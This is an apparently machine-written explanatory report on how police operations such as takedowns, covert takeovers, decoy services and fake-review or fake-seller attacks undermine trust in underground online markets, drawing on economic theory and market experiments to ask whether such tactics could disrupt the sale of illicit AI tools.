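# Police operations that undermine trust in underground markets, and whether they could disrupt the sale of illicit AI tools

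## Why illegal online markets depend on trust, and how police attack it

Illegal online markets are websites, discussion boards and chat channels where people trade things the law forbids, from drugs and stolen card numbers to malicious software and attacks for hire. Police have mostly fought them with arrests and takedowns. In a takedown, police seize the servers or domain names that an illegal service runs on. *Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* (Sebagh, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2022) also considers attacks on the reputations that users rely on when they deal with each other. These attacks are one kind of trust-eroding operation, which is police action meant to make the users of an illegal market doubt the market, its operators or each other.

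### What people trade, and where

A market is a site that handles the sale itself. Sellers post listings, buyers pay through the site, and the operators collect fees. A forum is a discussion board where people advertise, ask for advice and argue, but often close their deals elsewhere. Dread is a forum on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software such as the Tor browser, which hides the locations of sites and visitors. According to Open Measures' *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets* (2026), Dread's busiest boards over the past year dealt with drugs, fraud, hacking and the markets themselves, and many users advertise on them before sending customers to other platforms to pay.

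The two overlap in practice. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studied exploit.in, a large Russian-language hacking forum where trusted intermediaries hold payments and settle disputes, much as a market's staff would. Markets can also operate outside the dark web. Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language market serving scammers and money launderers, ran on the messaging app Telegram. The analysis firm Elliptic estimates that it has processed at least $24 billion since 2022, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026).

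In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) sorts profit-driven cybercrime into technical products and services (malware, access to hijacked computers), attacks and extortion, hosting, stolen data, scams, and cashing out (turning online gains into spendable money). Drug markets mostly serve other customers but work in similar ways. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) found that drugs and electronic goods, such as hacked account credentials, made up about 99 percent of what was on offer on Agora and Evolution, the two dominant darknet markets of 2014 and 2015.

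Illicit AI tools, a newer commodity, are AI models or services that people sell or share for crime, or access to lawful models that someone obtained unlawfully, for example with a stolen account. Some are wrappers, services that pass customers' requests to someone else's AI model, often under a new brand name. Others are altered copies of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and change. Sellers advertise capable models without restrictions, but as in older illegal markets, buyers can't easily check before paying what they are really getting or how long it will work. Any judgement about whether police could exploit that doubt rests largely on how well the same methods worked against drug markets, hacking forums and attack services.

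### What stands in for the law

A buyer on an illegal online market who pays and receives nothing has no contract to enforce and usually doesn't know who the seller is. Reporting the loss to the police would mean confessing to the attempted purchase. Greene (2024), in *Trusting the Untrustworthy*, adds that illicit trade lacks product standards and an official third party to resolve disputes. Offline, criminals partly compensate with violence, kinship and long acquaintance. Lusthaus points out that nicknames hide people's identities online, so a cheated customer cannot find the seller to use force against them.

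Lusthaus, who interviewed almost 250 investigators, security professionals and former cybercriminals, considers it a paradox that an industry grew up under such conditions. The economist Douglass North offers part of the explanation. He argued that cooperation is easy when a small number of people deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's record, but hard among many strangers who deal only once. Institutions can help strangers cooperate, and the underground has built several.

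The simplest basis for trust is a long-standing nickname. Anyone can invent a name in a minute, so a new one is worth little, but a seller who has used the same name for years has something to lose. The nickname comes with a rating, a public score built from other users' feedback. On exploit.in, the score is the sum of all positive and negative votes a user has received. Jeannot and colleagues quote a member asking why anyone would buy from people with no reputation or deposit. Newcomers work for free in exchange for reviews.

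When the darknet market Evolution vanished overnight in 2015, its sellers had to open new accounts on Agora without their old ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert used this to estimate the return on reputation, which is the extra income a seller earns from a better rating. They matched the old and new accounts by the sellers' public encryption keys, which stayed the same. On average, the sellers' prices fell by up to 9 percent and took 12 to 13 weeks to recover, about as long as a new seller needs to build a high rating. The sellers lost about $4,800 each in revenue. Earlier estimates for darknet markets were much smaller, but they compared sellers who differed in many other ways. Eschenbaum and Liebert followed the same sellers as they lost their ratings through no choice of their own.

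Escrow protects individual transactions by having a third party hold the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Members of exploit.in call this third party the guarantor, and moderators close the threads of sellers who ignore the norm of using one. To reopen a thread, the seller must pay a security deposit, which ranged from $500 to $1,800 in the observed cases. The forum also charges $200 for registration, which provides some vetting of new members.

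Cheating remains common despite these safeguards. Jeannot and colleagues studied the trade in crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus programs, and report that experienced members believe most crypter sellers are swindlers or sell poor work. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it means that police operations of this kind add to distrust that is already widespread. One-time buyers are the most exposed because they have no trusted supplier to go back to.

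### One purchase, from search to delivery

*Policing the Cybercrime Script of Darknet Drug Markets* (Jardine, 2021) divides a darknet drug purchase, such as buying a gram of MDMA from a market built like Agora, into four stages: gathering information, opening an account, the exchange, and delivery.

The buyer begins by reading forums to learn which markets are working and which sellers are honest. This already requires trust, because sellers may write their own praise and links may lead to fake sites. Open Measures found that the spread of AI around these markets has led some potential buyers to second-guess their purchases.

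Next the buyer opens an account and moves bitcoin into a wallet on the site. The wallet looks like the buyer's own, but the market's operators control it and can close it at will. In an exit scam, the operators close the whole market and keep the users' money. The operators of Evolution, the largest market of its day, did this in March 2015. They blocked withdrawals, blamed technical problems, and within a week had disappeared with about $34 million. Evolution had a reputation for professionalism, and traders took two or three days to begin to understand what was happening.

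The buyer then compares listings. Each shows a price, a rating and the number of past sales, and often a sales pitch. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* describes refund policies, loyalty programmes and notes on how the seller disguises the parcel. To order, the buyer must give the seller a postal address, normally in encrypted form, and trust the seller not to misuse it. Payment goes into escrow unless the seller insists on receiving the money before the goods arrive, in which case only the seller's reputation protects the buyer. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (Janetos and Tilly, 2017) reports that some sellers on Agora required early payment.

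The final step is delivery by post. If the parcel arrives, the buyer confirms it, the market releases the money to the seller, and the buyer leaves a rating for future customers. If it does not arrive, the buyer cannot tell whether the seller cheated, the parcel was lost or an officer seized it. The seller also risks dealing with a customer who falsely denies receiving the parcel or who is a police officer.

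Buying data or software on a forum works differently. *The online stolen data market* (Hutchings and Holt, 2016) describes sellers who advertise in public, negotiate in private, and usually want payment up front unless the parties use escrow. On some forums, moderators test a sample of the goods before they allow the advertisement. Buyers of a service also have to trust the seller to keep working after delivery. A crypter, for example, may need an update every day or two to keep evading antivirus programs. Some sellers offer a guarantee of three to seven days.

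### How police attack that trust

Buyers on illegal online markets fear that the seller will cheat them, that the market's operator will betray them, and that the police are watching. Police methods differ in which of these fears they increase.

The most familiar method is to take down a market and announce it publicly. In September 2026, US authorities obtained a warrant to seize Xinbi Guarantee's Telegram channels, took $52.8 million from wallets connected to the market, and described the action at a press conference. Users who hear such news learn that the police were watching, and perhaps also that they can lose money held by an operator. But a takedown also removes the site, so any later fall in trade may be due more to its absence than to a loss of trust.

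In a covert takeover, police secretly run a real market, as the Dutch police did with the drug market Hansa in 2017 and the FBI had done years earlier with the forum DarkMarket. During the operation, police need users to trust the market so that they keep trading and giving themselves away. The damage to trust comes when the police reveal what they did. Users then fear that a market's operator will betray them, and this fear can spread to markets the police never touched, because users noticed nothing wrong with the one the police ran.

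Police build decoy services from scratch to identify, warn or confuse would-be customers. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters and showed warnings to people who registered. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) say the aim is to "weaken trust in the market" and make users feel more at risk. Decoys rely mainly on users' fear that the police are watching, and to a lesser extent on their suspicion of unfamiliar operators.

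Influence policing uses targeted messages, such as search adverts or forum posts, rather than traps to change what potential offenders believe about risk. According to Europol's *Organised crime online* (2025), in July 2025 authorities used a messaging app to remind several hundred suspected supporters of NoName057(16), a network that carries out denial-of-service attacks, of their criminal liability. A general warning may add little on forums whose members already expect surveillance. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) notes that administrators commonly warn of police and data-gathering bots, and that officers sometimes announce themselves as a deterrent. A message to a named person is harder to ignore. Police can also direct publicity at operators, which increases the fear of betrayal by the operator. In 2024, they used the website of the ransomware group LockBit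 to expose and mock the group.

The remaining methods sabotage reputations or deliveries, exploiting buyers' fear that sellers will cheat them. In a slander attack, officers post false bad reviews of honest sellers. Researchers from the University of Cyprus and Boston University proposed using fake reviews against darknet markets in 2015, as Motherboard reported. In a Sybil attack, police create many fake seller accounts that take orders and do not deliver. (The Extra-Legal Governance Institute also uses the term for officers who pose as criminals and default on purchases.) In a delivery attack, police intercept or spoil goods from real sellers after purchase, so that buyers blame the seller. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) tested a disruption of this kind in a web-based experiment. In this literature, sabotage has mostly been proposed or tested in experiments,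 while takeovers and decoys have been used in real cases.

Hutchings and Holt see problems with the Sybil attack. The fake sellers first have to praise each other to build up their ratings, and since sellers with good feedback can charge more, the extra praise might help real sellers too. The public might also object to police taking money for goods they never meant to send. Slander avoids both problems, as does a milder version of the Sybil attack in which police flood a market with fake sellers who never answer. However, careful moderators may ban accounts that refuse to supply a sample.

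The three fears probably lead to different behaviour. Buyers who expect a seller to cheat them can look for one with a better rating, and buyers who distrust a market's operator can change markets. Only fear of the police gives them a reason to stop buying online altogether, and even then they may just take more care.

### Three outcomes that reports confuse

A claim that an operation "worked" can refer to activity on the targeted site, the total amount of crime, or offenders' perception of risk, and any of these can change without the others. Vu and colleagues measured all three for the international action against booters that began in December 2022. Seized booters that came back under new domain names saw a lasting drop of 80 to 90 percent in visits. The worldwide number of denial-of-service attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent but recovered within about six weeks. On the forum Hack Forums,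 the belief that booters were legal or that police ignored them had become much less common than five years earlier.

Activity on a site can fall without a matching fall in total crime, usually because of displacement, where offenders move to another market, method or place instead of stopping. After Evolution's exit scam, for example, the number of sellers on Agora rose suddenly. Jardine concludes that closing a darknet market tends to reduce illicit activity only briefly. Many people on these sites also commit no crime there. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) notes that presence on a forum does not equal criminal engagement, so a drop in visits may partly reflect onlookers losing interest. Europol reports that markets and ransomware groups now splinter and don't last as long, and that this makes the people behind them harder to identify, so fragmentation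 is not a clear sign of progress.

Trust-eroding operations aim most directly to change people's perception of risk, which is also the hardest outcome to measure. Most of the evidence comes from forum posts. Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest after the booter operation, but only in a small number of posts, and these would not include frightened users who left without posting about it.

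## What economic and deterrence theory predict

Economists have long studied how buyers' fear of dishonest sellers affects trade, and criminologists have studied how offenders' fear of arrest affects crime. Police operations that undermine trust try to exploit both fears. In theory, either fear should reduce sales, but the two should affect prices differently, and newcomers should react more strongly than regular customers.

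### Why distrust can stop trade

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how dishonest sellers can drive honest ones out of business. In its main example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon" (a bad car), but buyers cannot tell. Both kinds therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars withdraw too.

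In Akerlof's model, this can continue until nobody trades. Suppose that cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If everyone could see the quality, owners and buyers could agree on a price for every car. If only owners can see it, they will sell for $1,000 only if their cars are worth that or less to them. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, the average car on sale is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer.

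The harm from dishonesty therefore includes the honest deals that never happen as well as the money that cheats take. Losing those deals harms society when the trade is legal, but police attacking a criminal market want to prevent deals. Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called his article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

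Most markets survive because traders find ways to vouch for quality. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, and brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. He also describes how investors in India, where outsiders risked losing their money, relied on firms with a reputation for honesty or on members of their own community. Those firms could charge extra because few others had such a reputation. Escrow, seller ratings and invitation-only groups serve similar purposes in underground markets.

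Gallo and colleagues summarise two explanations of how reputation keeps quality up. Buyers may use a seller's past behaviour to judge what kind of person the seller is, or sellers may behave well because they fear losing future customers. In the second explanation, a seller weighs the money from one theft against the extra income that a good name will bring later. This suggests that even ordinary takedowns could make sellers less honest, because a good name is worth less on a market that may disappear next month.

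### Proposals to turn criminal markets into markets for lemons

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants*, Franklin, Paxson and colleagues (2007) applied Akerlof's idea to crime. Over seven months in 2006, they recorded more than 13 million public messages from over 100,000 nicknames in chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers, bank logins and access to hacked computers. The channels' administrators gave a "verified" mark to traders who had shown themselves trustworthy. Many participants dealt only with verified partners, or made unverified ones complete their side of the deal first.

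Franklin and colleagues considered arrests and takedowns expensive, partly because they can require cooperation between several countries, and noted that markets often reappear under new management. They sketched two cheaper methods, the Sybil attack and the slander attack. In a Sybil attack, police would create fake sellers and get each one verified. Buyers who couldn't tell them from real verified sellers would eventually refuse to pay the higher prices verified sellers ask. Traders in these channels earned verified status by giving away good card data, so the researchers suggested reposting numbers already seen in other channels. That would have cost almost nothing, but it would also have spread the victims' details further.

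They illustrated the slander attack with two sellers, Honest Harry, who is verified, and Dishonest Dale, who is not. Harry charges more because buyers expect him to deliver. When false complaints make him lose his verified status, buyers offer him less and he refuses to sell at that price. Fewer deals then succeed, because some buyers leave and others try Dale, who may cheat them. The argument depends on Harry being unable to afford a lower price, which may be wrong for digital goods because they often cost very little to copy.

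Hutchings and Holt describe a variant called the "fake peach" attack, in which officers pose as sellers and actually deliver the goods so that they can identify the buyers. Customers would have no complaint about the goods, but once they learned of the operation, they would have reason to fear that any seller might be an officer.

Franklin and colleagues called their proposals preliminary and admitted that they relied on oversimplifications. They expected markets to respond by looking for suspicious patterns of recommendations or by making new identities more expensive. The second response would make an open market more closed, which they counted as a partial success because new people would find it harder to enter cybercrime.

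### What if the market is already full of cheats?

Two Microsoft researchers, Herley and Florêncio (2009), soon objected that criminals were already doing all this to each other. Their paper, *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, argued that the chat channels met every condition for a market for lemons. Only the sellers knew whether they meant to deliver. A screenshot of a bank balance proved nothing, because anyone could alter it, and even a genuine seller could sell the same login to several people. A trader exposed as a cheat could start again under a new nickname.

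They agreed that the Sybil attack made sense in theory. Suppose a stolen card number costs the seller $1.00 to obtain, sells for $1.25 and brings the buyer $1.50 on average. If 1,000 good numbers are on offer and police add 1,000 worthless ones, the average number is worth $0.75 to a buyer. That is less than a good number costs the seller, so trade stops. But cheats, whom traders call "rippers", were already flooding the channels with worthless offers.

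Herley and Florêncio compared the effect to a tax on every transaction. To illustrate how high it might be, they assumed that a working card number sold for $3.50 and yielded $35 in fraud, because banks blocked 90 percent of the $350 that a thief might otherwise take. They also assumed that buyers wanted to double their money, so buyers would accept the $3.50 price even if rippers made 80 percent of the offers. That figure is not a measurement, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. If banks blocked 95 percent of the fraud, it would fall to 60 percent. None of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had documented a completed sale, so nobody could observe the true rate.

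Traders can avoid the tax by returning to partners who delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected the underground economy to have two tiers. Organised groups and established partners would do most of the profitable business in private, while beginners, people without useful contacts and rippers would be left with the open channels. If they are right, police who sabotage an open market mainly hurt people who earn little from it.

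One reply is that beginners start in the lower tier. In Computerworld's *Social engineering*, Franklin said that much of the illegal activity online was accessible to "absolute newbies". Hutchings and Holt argue that spreading distrust in the lower tier could make it harder for both buyers and sellers to reach the higher one. Herley and Florêncio themselves note that someone may go through several bad deals in an open market to find a reliable partner. If police make that search harder, fewer people may complete it.

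The chat logs contain some evidence that beginners kept arriving. The channels had a command that supposedly looked up a card's credit limit, but it didn't work, and anyone who used it in public gave the card number away. Users nevertheless submitted 25,696 different card numbers, and use of the command generally grew. Franklin and colleagues suggested that new people kept joining and falling for the trick, though they couldn't rule out that users were entering fake numbers.

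Small-time offenders also matter because the harm they do can far exceed what they earn. Herley and Florêncio compare a skilled phisher (someone who tricks people into revealing passwords), who obtains 100 passwords per million emails, with an unskilled one who obtains a single password. The unskilled phisher steals far less but imposes a similar burden on mail systems, support staff and recipients. Herley and Florêncio doubt that police pressure would deter such people much, since beginners who hope for a big reward already accept losses and risk. They suggest publishing accurate figures on how little most cybercriminals earn.

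Their criticism also fits some markets better than others. The chat channels distinguished only between verified and unverified traders. Later markets such as Agora had detailed ratings and escrow. Eschenbaum and Liebert found that sellers lost income when they lost their ratings, which suggests that buyers there relied on the ratings. Such a market has more trust for police to damage than a channel where most people already expect to be cheated.

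### When does a buyer give up?

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how the fear of cheats and the fear of the police work together. A tool is worth $200 to a buyer and costs $100, payable in advance. Let *h* be the chance that the seller is honest, *p* the chance that the police identify the buyer, and *L* the cost to the buyer if they do. A buyer who cares only about the average result will purchase if

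200*h* − 100 − *pL* > 0.

| Buyer's situation | *h* | *p* | *L* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, no police risk | 0.8 | 0 | – | $60 |
| Newcomer, police risk only | 0.8 | 0.02 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Newcomer, decoys that do not deliver, no police risk | 0.65 | 0 | – | $30 |
| Newcomer, police risk and decoys | 0.65 | 0.02 | $2,000 | −$10 |
| Returning buyer who knows the seller, police risk | 1 | 0.02 | $2,000 | $60 |

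The police risk and the decoys stop the newcomer only in combination. Without the police risk, the newcomer buys if more than half of the sellers are honest, and the risk raises that threshold to 70 percent. The returning buyer still expects to gain $60 and keeps buying. To deter this buyer too, police would have to raise the chance of identification above 5 percent or make the buyer doubt the trusted seller, for instance by revealing that officers had taken over other sellers' accounts.

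Sellers and markets can respond too. In the example, a seller could bring the newcomer back by cutting the price by a little more than $10, and a market could do so by offering reliable escrow. If the buyer gets the $100 back whenever a seller fails to deliver, the expected gain with both police risk and decoys is $25 instead of −$10. Fake sellers may achieve little on a market where buyers trust the escrow. A covert takeover of the market could remove that protection once buyers learn about the takeover.

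### How fear of the police works

In the formula, doubling the chance of identification has the same effect as doubling the loss it causes the offender. Research on real offenders suggests that the chance matters more. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in the eighteenth century that punishment that is certain, even if moderate, makes a stronger impression than cruel punishment. Nagin (2017), in *Deterrence*, reviewed the modern evidence and concluded more narrowly that the certainty of getting caught deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment.

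Much of the evidence on severity comes from changes in the law or in how it applies to a particular person. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law, under which offenders faced 25 years or more in prison for a third serious crime, did reduce arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 percent. Nagin concludes that making an already long sentence longer adds little. Punishment must still be unpleasant to deter people, however. In one experiment, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a strong incentive to pay overdue fines.

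The evidence on policing is more encouraging. In an experiment in Minneapolis, police doubled their patrols, on average, at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent compared with similar locations. Nagin thinks that police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence persuades people not to offend. The risk of arrest may matter so much partly because people who are arrested can lose their job or their family's respect, whatever the court decides later. For a buyer on an illegal market, *L* may therefore consist largely of the consequences of exposure rather than the sentence.

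Most of these studies concern street crime, and their results may not fully apply to online crime. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. Police presence may have less effect on crimes that people can commit whether or not a patrol is nearby. But Hutchings and Holt cite some research on online offenders that also finds that detection deters more than harsh punishment.

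A risk can only deter people who know about it. *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* (Apel, 2013), a review of research on beliefs about punishment, found that the average citizen has a reasonable idea of which penalties the law allows but a poor idea of how likely they are. Young people and offenders judge the risks better for common offences such as marijuana use. A survey by the criminologist Gary Kleck and co-authors is less encouraging for the police. They interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties and found no strong link between a county's punishment rates and its residents' sense of risk, whether or not the residents were criminals (Crime and Justice Research Alliance, *Gary Kleck*).

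Police may be able to raise the perceived risk by publicizing trust-eroding operations, without making many more arrests. This is the idea behind influence policing. But an operation that few users hear about should deter few of them, however many people it identifies.

Fear can also fade with experience. Apel reports that people who commit a crime and avoid arrest tend to lower their estimate of the risk, and that their own experiences affect them more than other people's. Suppose the newcomer in the example above estimated the risk at 2 percent after hearing of 50 purchases, one of which led to identification. After hearing of 50 more that ended safely, the newcomer would put the risk at 1 percent. The expected gain would rise from −$10 to $10, and buying would look worthwhile again. Regular customers should regain confidence sooner, since they can learn from their own purchases.

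Offenders who take the risk seriously may still not stop. The criminologist Jack Gibbs distinguished absolute deterrence, where fear of punishment keeps someone from committing a type of crime at all, from restrictive deterrence, where an offender cuts back to reduce the risk. Bruce Jacobs later extended restrictive deterrence to offenders who change their methods to avoid detection. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* (2021), a review of 34 studies, gives many examples. Some drug dealers sell cannabis instead of heroin because the penalty is lower, and others move when police increase patrols. Many prefer regular customers, since a stranger may be an undercover officer.

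Like the fear of being cheated, this preference gives people in online markets a reason to deal with partners they already know. Sales to strangers could therefore fall much more than crime does.

If the public regards fake sales or false reviews as unfair, an operation could weaken belief that the police are legitimate, a reason for obeying the law that has nothing to do with risk and so is missing from the buyer's calculation. Hutchings and Holt cite surveys of New Yorkers in which this belief predicted obedience to the law better than fear of punishment did. They note that police could avoid the problem by publicising real flaws in criminal products, such as phishing kits that secretly send the stolen passwords to the kit's author.

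### Predictions that the evidence can test

If trust-eroding operations work as theory suggests, sales should fall, mostly because newcomers buy less. The number of active buyers could therefore fall by a larger percentage than total revenue. If sales fell on only one market, that would be consistent with buyers distrusting its sellers or operators. Fear of the police should also reduce sales on markets that the operation did not target.

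If buyers become more suspicious of unknown sellers but still believe the ratings, the return on reputation should rise. In the example with police risk, a buyer would pay up to $160 for the tool from a fully trusted seller and up to $120 from an unknown one. If decoys lower *h* to 0.65, the most an unknown seller could charge falls to $90, and the gap grows from $40 to $70. Fear of the police alone would lower both prices equally and leave the gap unchanged, so a higher return on reputation is better evidence of distrust between buyers and sellers than a fall in sales is. But if fake reviews make the ratings worthless, the return should fall, which fits Franklin and colleagues' prediction that buyers would stop paying extra for verified sellers. Police records from the Hansa operation allow a direct test of whether the return rose or fell.

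Trade should also shift toward established sellers. Akerlof warned that institutions that protect buyers from bad quality can concentrate power. A seller whom everyone trusts can charge more when others look risky. Police could shrink a market while making its largest sellers richer, although a few large sellers might be easier to investigate.

Displacement is harder to predict. Nagin reports that extra patrols at high-crime locations did not push much crime into the surrounding streets, where crime sometimes fell too. Moving to another website is easier than finding a new street corner, but sellers who move may lose their ratings, as the sellers from Evolution did. Offenders can also change their methods. When British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards, fraud shifted to purchases that don't require the physical card.

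Finally, the effect should fade unless police renew the threat. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012), a follow-up to an experiment in Philadelphia, found that the deterrent effect weakened during 22-week patrols but not during 12-week patrols. Neither patrol length had a lasting effect after the patrols ended. Online, sales should recover as users hear of more safe purchases, and a second operation should push them down again. If sales stay low for months without a new threat, something other than fear is probably responsible, such as the loss of a site that nobody replaced.

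## Laboratory experiments on disrupting a market

Police cannot rerun an operation to see what a criminal market would have done without it, and sabotaging a real market for research would raise practical and ethical problems. Researchers can instead set up many copies of the same small market in an experiment, interfere with some of them and compare the results. Gallo and colleagues did this online with 392 paid volunteers. The market worked much worse when about one delivery in five went missing, but about as well as before when about one rating in five was false.

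### How the experimental market worked

Gallo and colleagues recruited US residents in early 2022 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs. Each group had three sellers and four buyers, who kept the same roles for 20 rounds. They traded in points worth two cents each, and the average participant earned about $13 for just under an hour.

At the start of each round, each seller decided how many goods to make (none, one or two) and whether to make them "regular" or "super". The first regular good cost 10 points to make and the second 20, while the first super good cost 50 and the second 100. The seller then chose a price and advertised the goods, and could lie about their number and quality. Sellers paid the production costs even if nobody bought the goods.

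The buyers then took turns in random order, and each could buy one good or nothing. They saw each good's price and advertised quality, along with the seller's identifying letter, average rating and last three ratings. A regular good was worth 30 points to a buyer and a super good 150. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller from 1 to 5.

Sellers could earn more by cheating. Suppose a seller advertises a super good for 100 points and a buyer pays for it. If the seller makes one, both sides gain 50 points. If the seller makes a regular good instead, the seller gains 90 and the buyer loses 70. A seller who makes nothing keeps all 100. Apart from conscience, only ratings and the hope of repeat customers gave sellers a reason to be honest.

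Each of the four conditions had 14 groups. In the baseline condition, nothing interfered with trade. In the rating condition, each rating had a 20 percent chance of changing at random to a different rating. In the delivery condition, each purchase had a 20 percent chance of not arriving, whatever the seller had made. The combined condition had both problems. The instructions gave participants these odds, but nobody learned which ratings were false, and a buyer who received nothing could not tell whether the seller had cheated.

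Police or their partners could interfere with some real goods in a similar way. Gallo and colleagues mention banks that cancel stolen cards after a sale, intelligence agencies that exploit bugs in malware, and police who damage a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) after a criminal sells it. AI companies might achieve a similar effect by banning resold accounts. ExLegi's 2023 seminar announcement, *Investigating slander and sybil attacks in cybercrime marketplaces using online experiments*, described the same project as a test of slander and Sybil attacks. But the experiment had no fake sellers, and the false ratings could be better or worse than the real ones.

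### Lost deliveries reduced trade

Gallo and colleagues based their main comparisons on the last ten rounds, because behaviour changed as participants gained experience.

| Average per round, last ten rounds | Baseline | False ratings | Lost deliveries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 29% | 35% | 9% | 7% |
| Earnings per seller (points) | 50 | 38 | 18 | 21 |
| Earnings per buyer (points) | −12 | 2 | −6 | −10 |
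| Goods sold per group | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Buyers who declined an available good | 25% | 34% | 40% | 41% |
| Largest seller's market share | 41% | 47% | 59% | 56% |

Efficiency here means the group's total gain as a share of the largest possible gain. A group could gain at most 350 points per round, by trading four super goods that were together worth 600 points and cost 250 to make. Baseline groups gained about 102 points, and their buyers lost money on average, so the market worked badly even without interference. Compared with this baseline, lost deliveries cut efficiency by 70 percent, and both problems together cut it by 76 percent. A regression using all 20 rounds gave similar falls of 60 and 77 percent.

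Efficiency fell partly because a good that never arrives is worth nothing to the buyer but may still have cost the seller money. With a fifth of deliveries missing, the largest gain a group could expect was 230 points instead of 350. Even measured against that lower maximum, efficiency was 55 percent below the baseline with lost deliveries and 64 percent below it with both problems.

This correction may be too small. If the goods in a baseline group were worth 300 points to buyers and cost 198 to make, the gain would be 102 points. Losing a fifth of the goods' value would remove 60 points, or 59 percent of the gain, even if no one changed their behavior, but the correction allows for a loss of only 34 percent.

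Sales are better evidence of distrust, because a sale counts whether or not the good arrives. Sales fell by 18 percent in the groups with only lost deliveries and by the same amount in the groups with both problems. Most of the drop came after the first ten rounds, in which these groups sold 2.7 or 2.8 goods per round, compared with 2.9 in the baseline groups. Buyers seem more likely to have become warier as they paid for goods and received nothing than to have been put off by the announced risk alone, which should have lowered sales from the start.

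Sellers' earnings fell by 63 percent when deliveries were lost and by 57 percent when both problems were present, while buyers' earnings did not change significantly. Buyers probably protected themselves by refusing high prices or staying out of the market.

### Why the largest seller gained

Lost deliveries also shifted trade toward the largest seller, as theory predicts when buyers become suspicious. By a rough estimate (market share multiplied by total sales), the largest seller's sales rose from about 1.2 to 1.4 goods per round, while the other two sellers' combined sales fell from about 1.7 to 1.0.

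Gallo and colleagues attribute this to the different risks sellers faced. A seller with one sale had a 20 percent chance of disappointing every customer that round, compared with 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) for a seller with two sales. If only one of the two goods arrived, a good rating from that customer could offset a bad one from the other.

The data fit this explanation. Sellers who lost all their deliveries were more likely to have unsold goods in the next round, but sellers who lost one of two deliveries were not. Sellers who lost both were also affected, so having at least one delivery arrive protected the larger sellers.

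The difference could be much greater on a real market. At the same rate of loss, a seller with five orders would lose all of them about 0.03 percent of the time, while a newcomer with one order would lose it 20 percent of the time. Delivery attacks might therefore keep new sellers out more effectively than they harm established ones.

The size of the shift is uncertain. In the simple comparison, the largest seller's share was 42 percent above the baseline with lost deliveries and 36 percent above it with both problems. In the regression, the increases were 31 and 18 percent.

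### Why false ratings did little

Random errors make ratings less accurate but not useless. Suppose an honest seller always earns a 5 and a cheat always earns a 1. If a fifth of the ratings change at random, the honest seller's average should fall to about 4.5 and the cheat's should rise to about 1.5, so buyers can still tell them apart. In the rating condition, buyers continued to favour sellers with higher averages.

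Fonseca and Peters (2017) found something similar in a game where investors decided how much money to entrust to strangers. Investors trusted strangers more when they received messages from earlier investors about the strangers' behaviour than when they received none, even when many of the messages were inaccurate.

Buyers could also rely on their own experience with sellers. In the baseline groups, 88 percent of buyers bought something when their seller from the previous round still had goods, but only 54 percent bought from someone else when that seller had none left. Buyers preferred their previous seller even after Gallo and colleagues accounted for price, advertised quality and ratings. But buyers in every condition could form relationships with sellers, so the experiment does not prove that these relationships caused the false ratings to fail.

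With only 14 groups per condition, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Given the published margins of error, false ratings could have reduced efficiency by up to about a third. Buyers in the rating condition declined to buy somewhat more often, but whether that difference is statistically significant depends on the method. Still, random false ratings clearly did less damage than lost deliveries.

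### An earlier pilot pointed the other way

*Policing Illegal Drug and Wildlife Trades* (Sebagh, 2021), an Oxford doctoral thesis, reports a November 2019 experiment that tested the same two kinds of interference on 138 participants in a university laboratory. False ratings did more damage than failed deliveries. Sebagh and colleagues later published an article presenting what appears to be the same pilot as a test of whether such experiments are feasible, so the thesis and the article should count as one piece of evidence.

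Each trading group had one buyer and two sellers, and the computer reshuffled the groups after each of 30 rounds. Sellers chose a price and one of three quality levels. The buyer picked a seller, who then decided whether to send the good. In some sessions, each rating had a 15 percent chance of changing at random. In others, a seller's decision to send had a 15 percent chance of failing.

The median asking price was 22.5 tokens in the undisturbed sessions, 20 in those with failed deliveries and 15 in those with false ratings. Sellers most often chose high quality in the undisturbed sessions, but they mostly chose medium quality in those with failed deliveries and low quality in those with false ratings.

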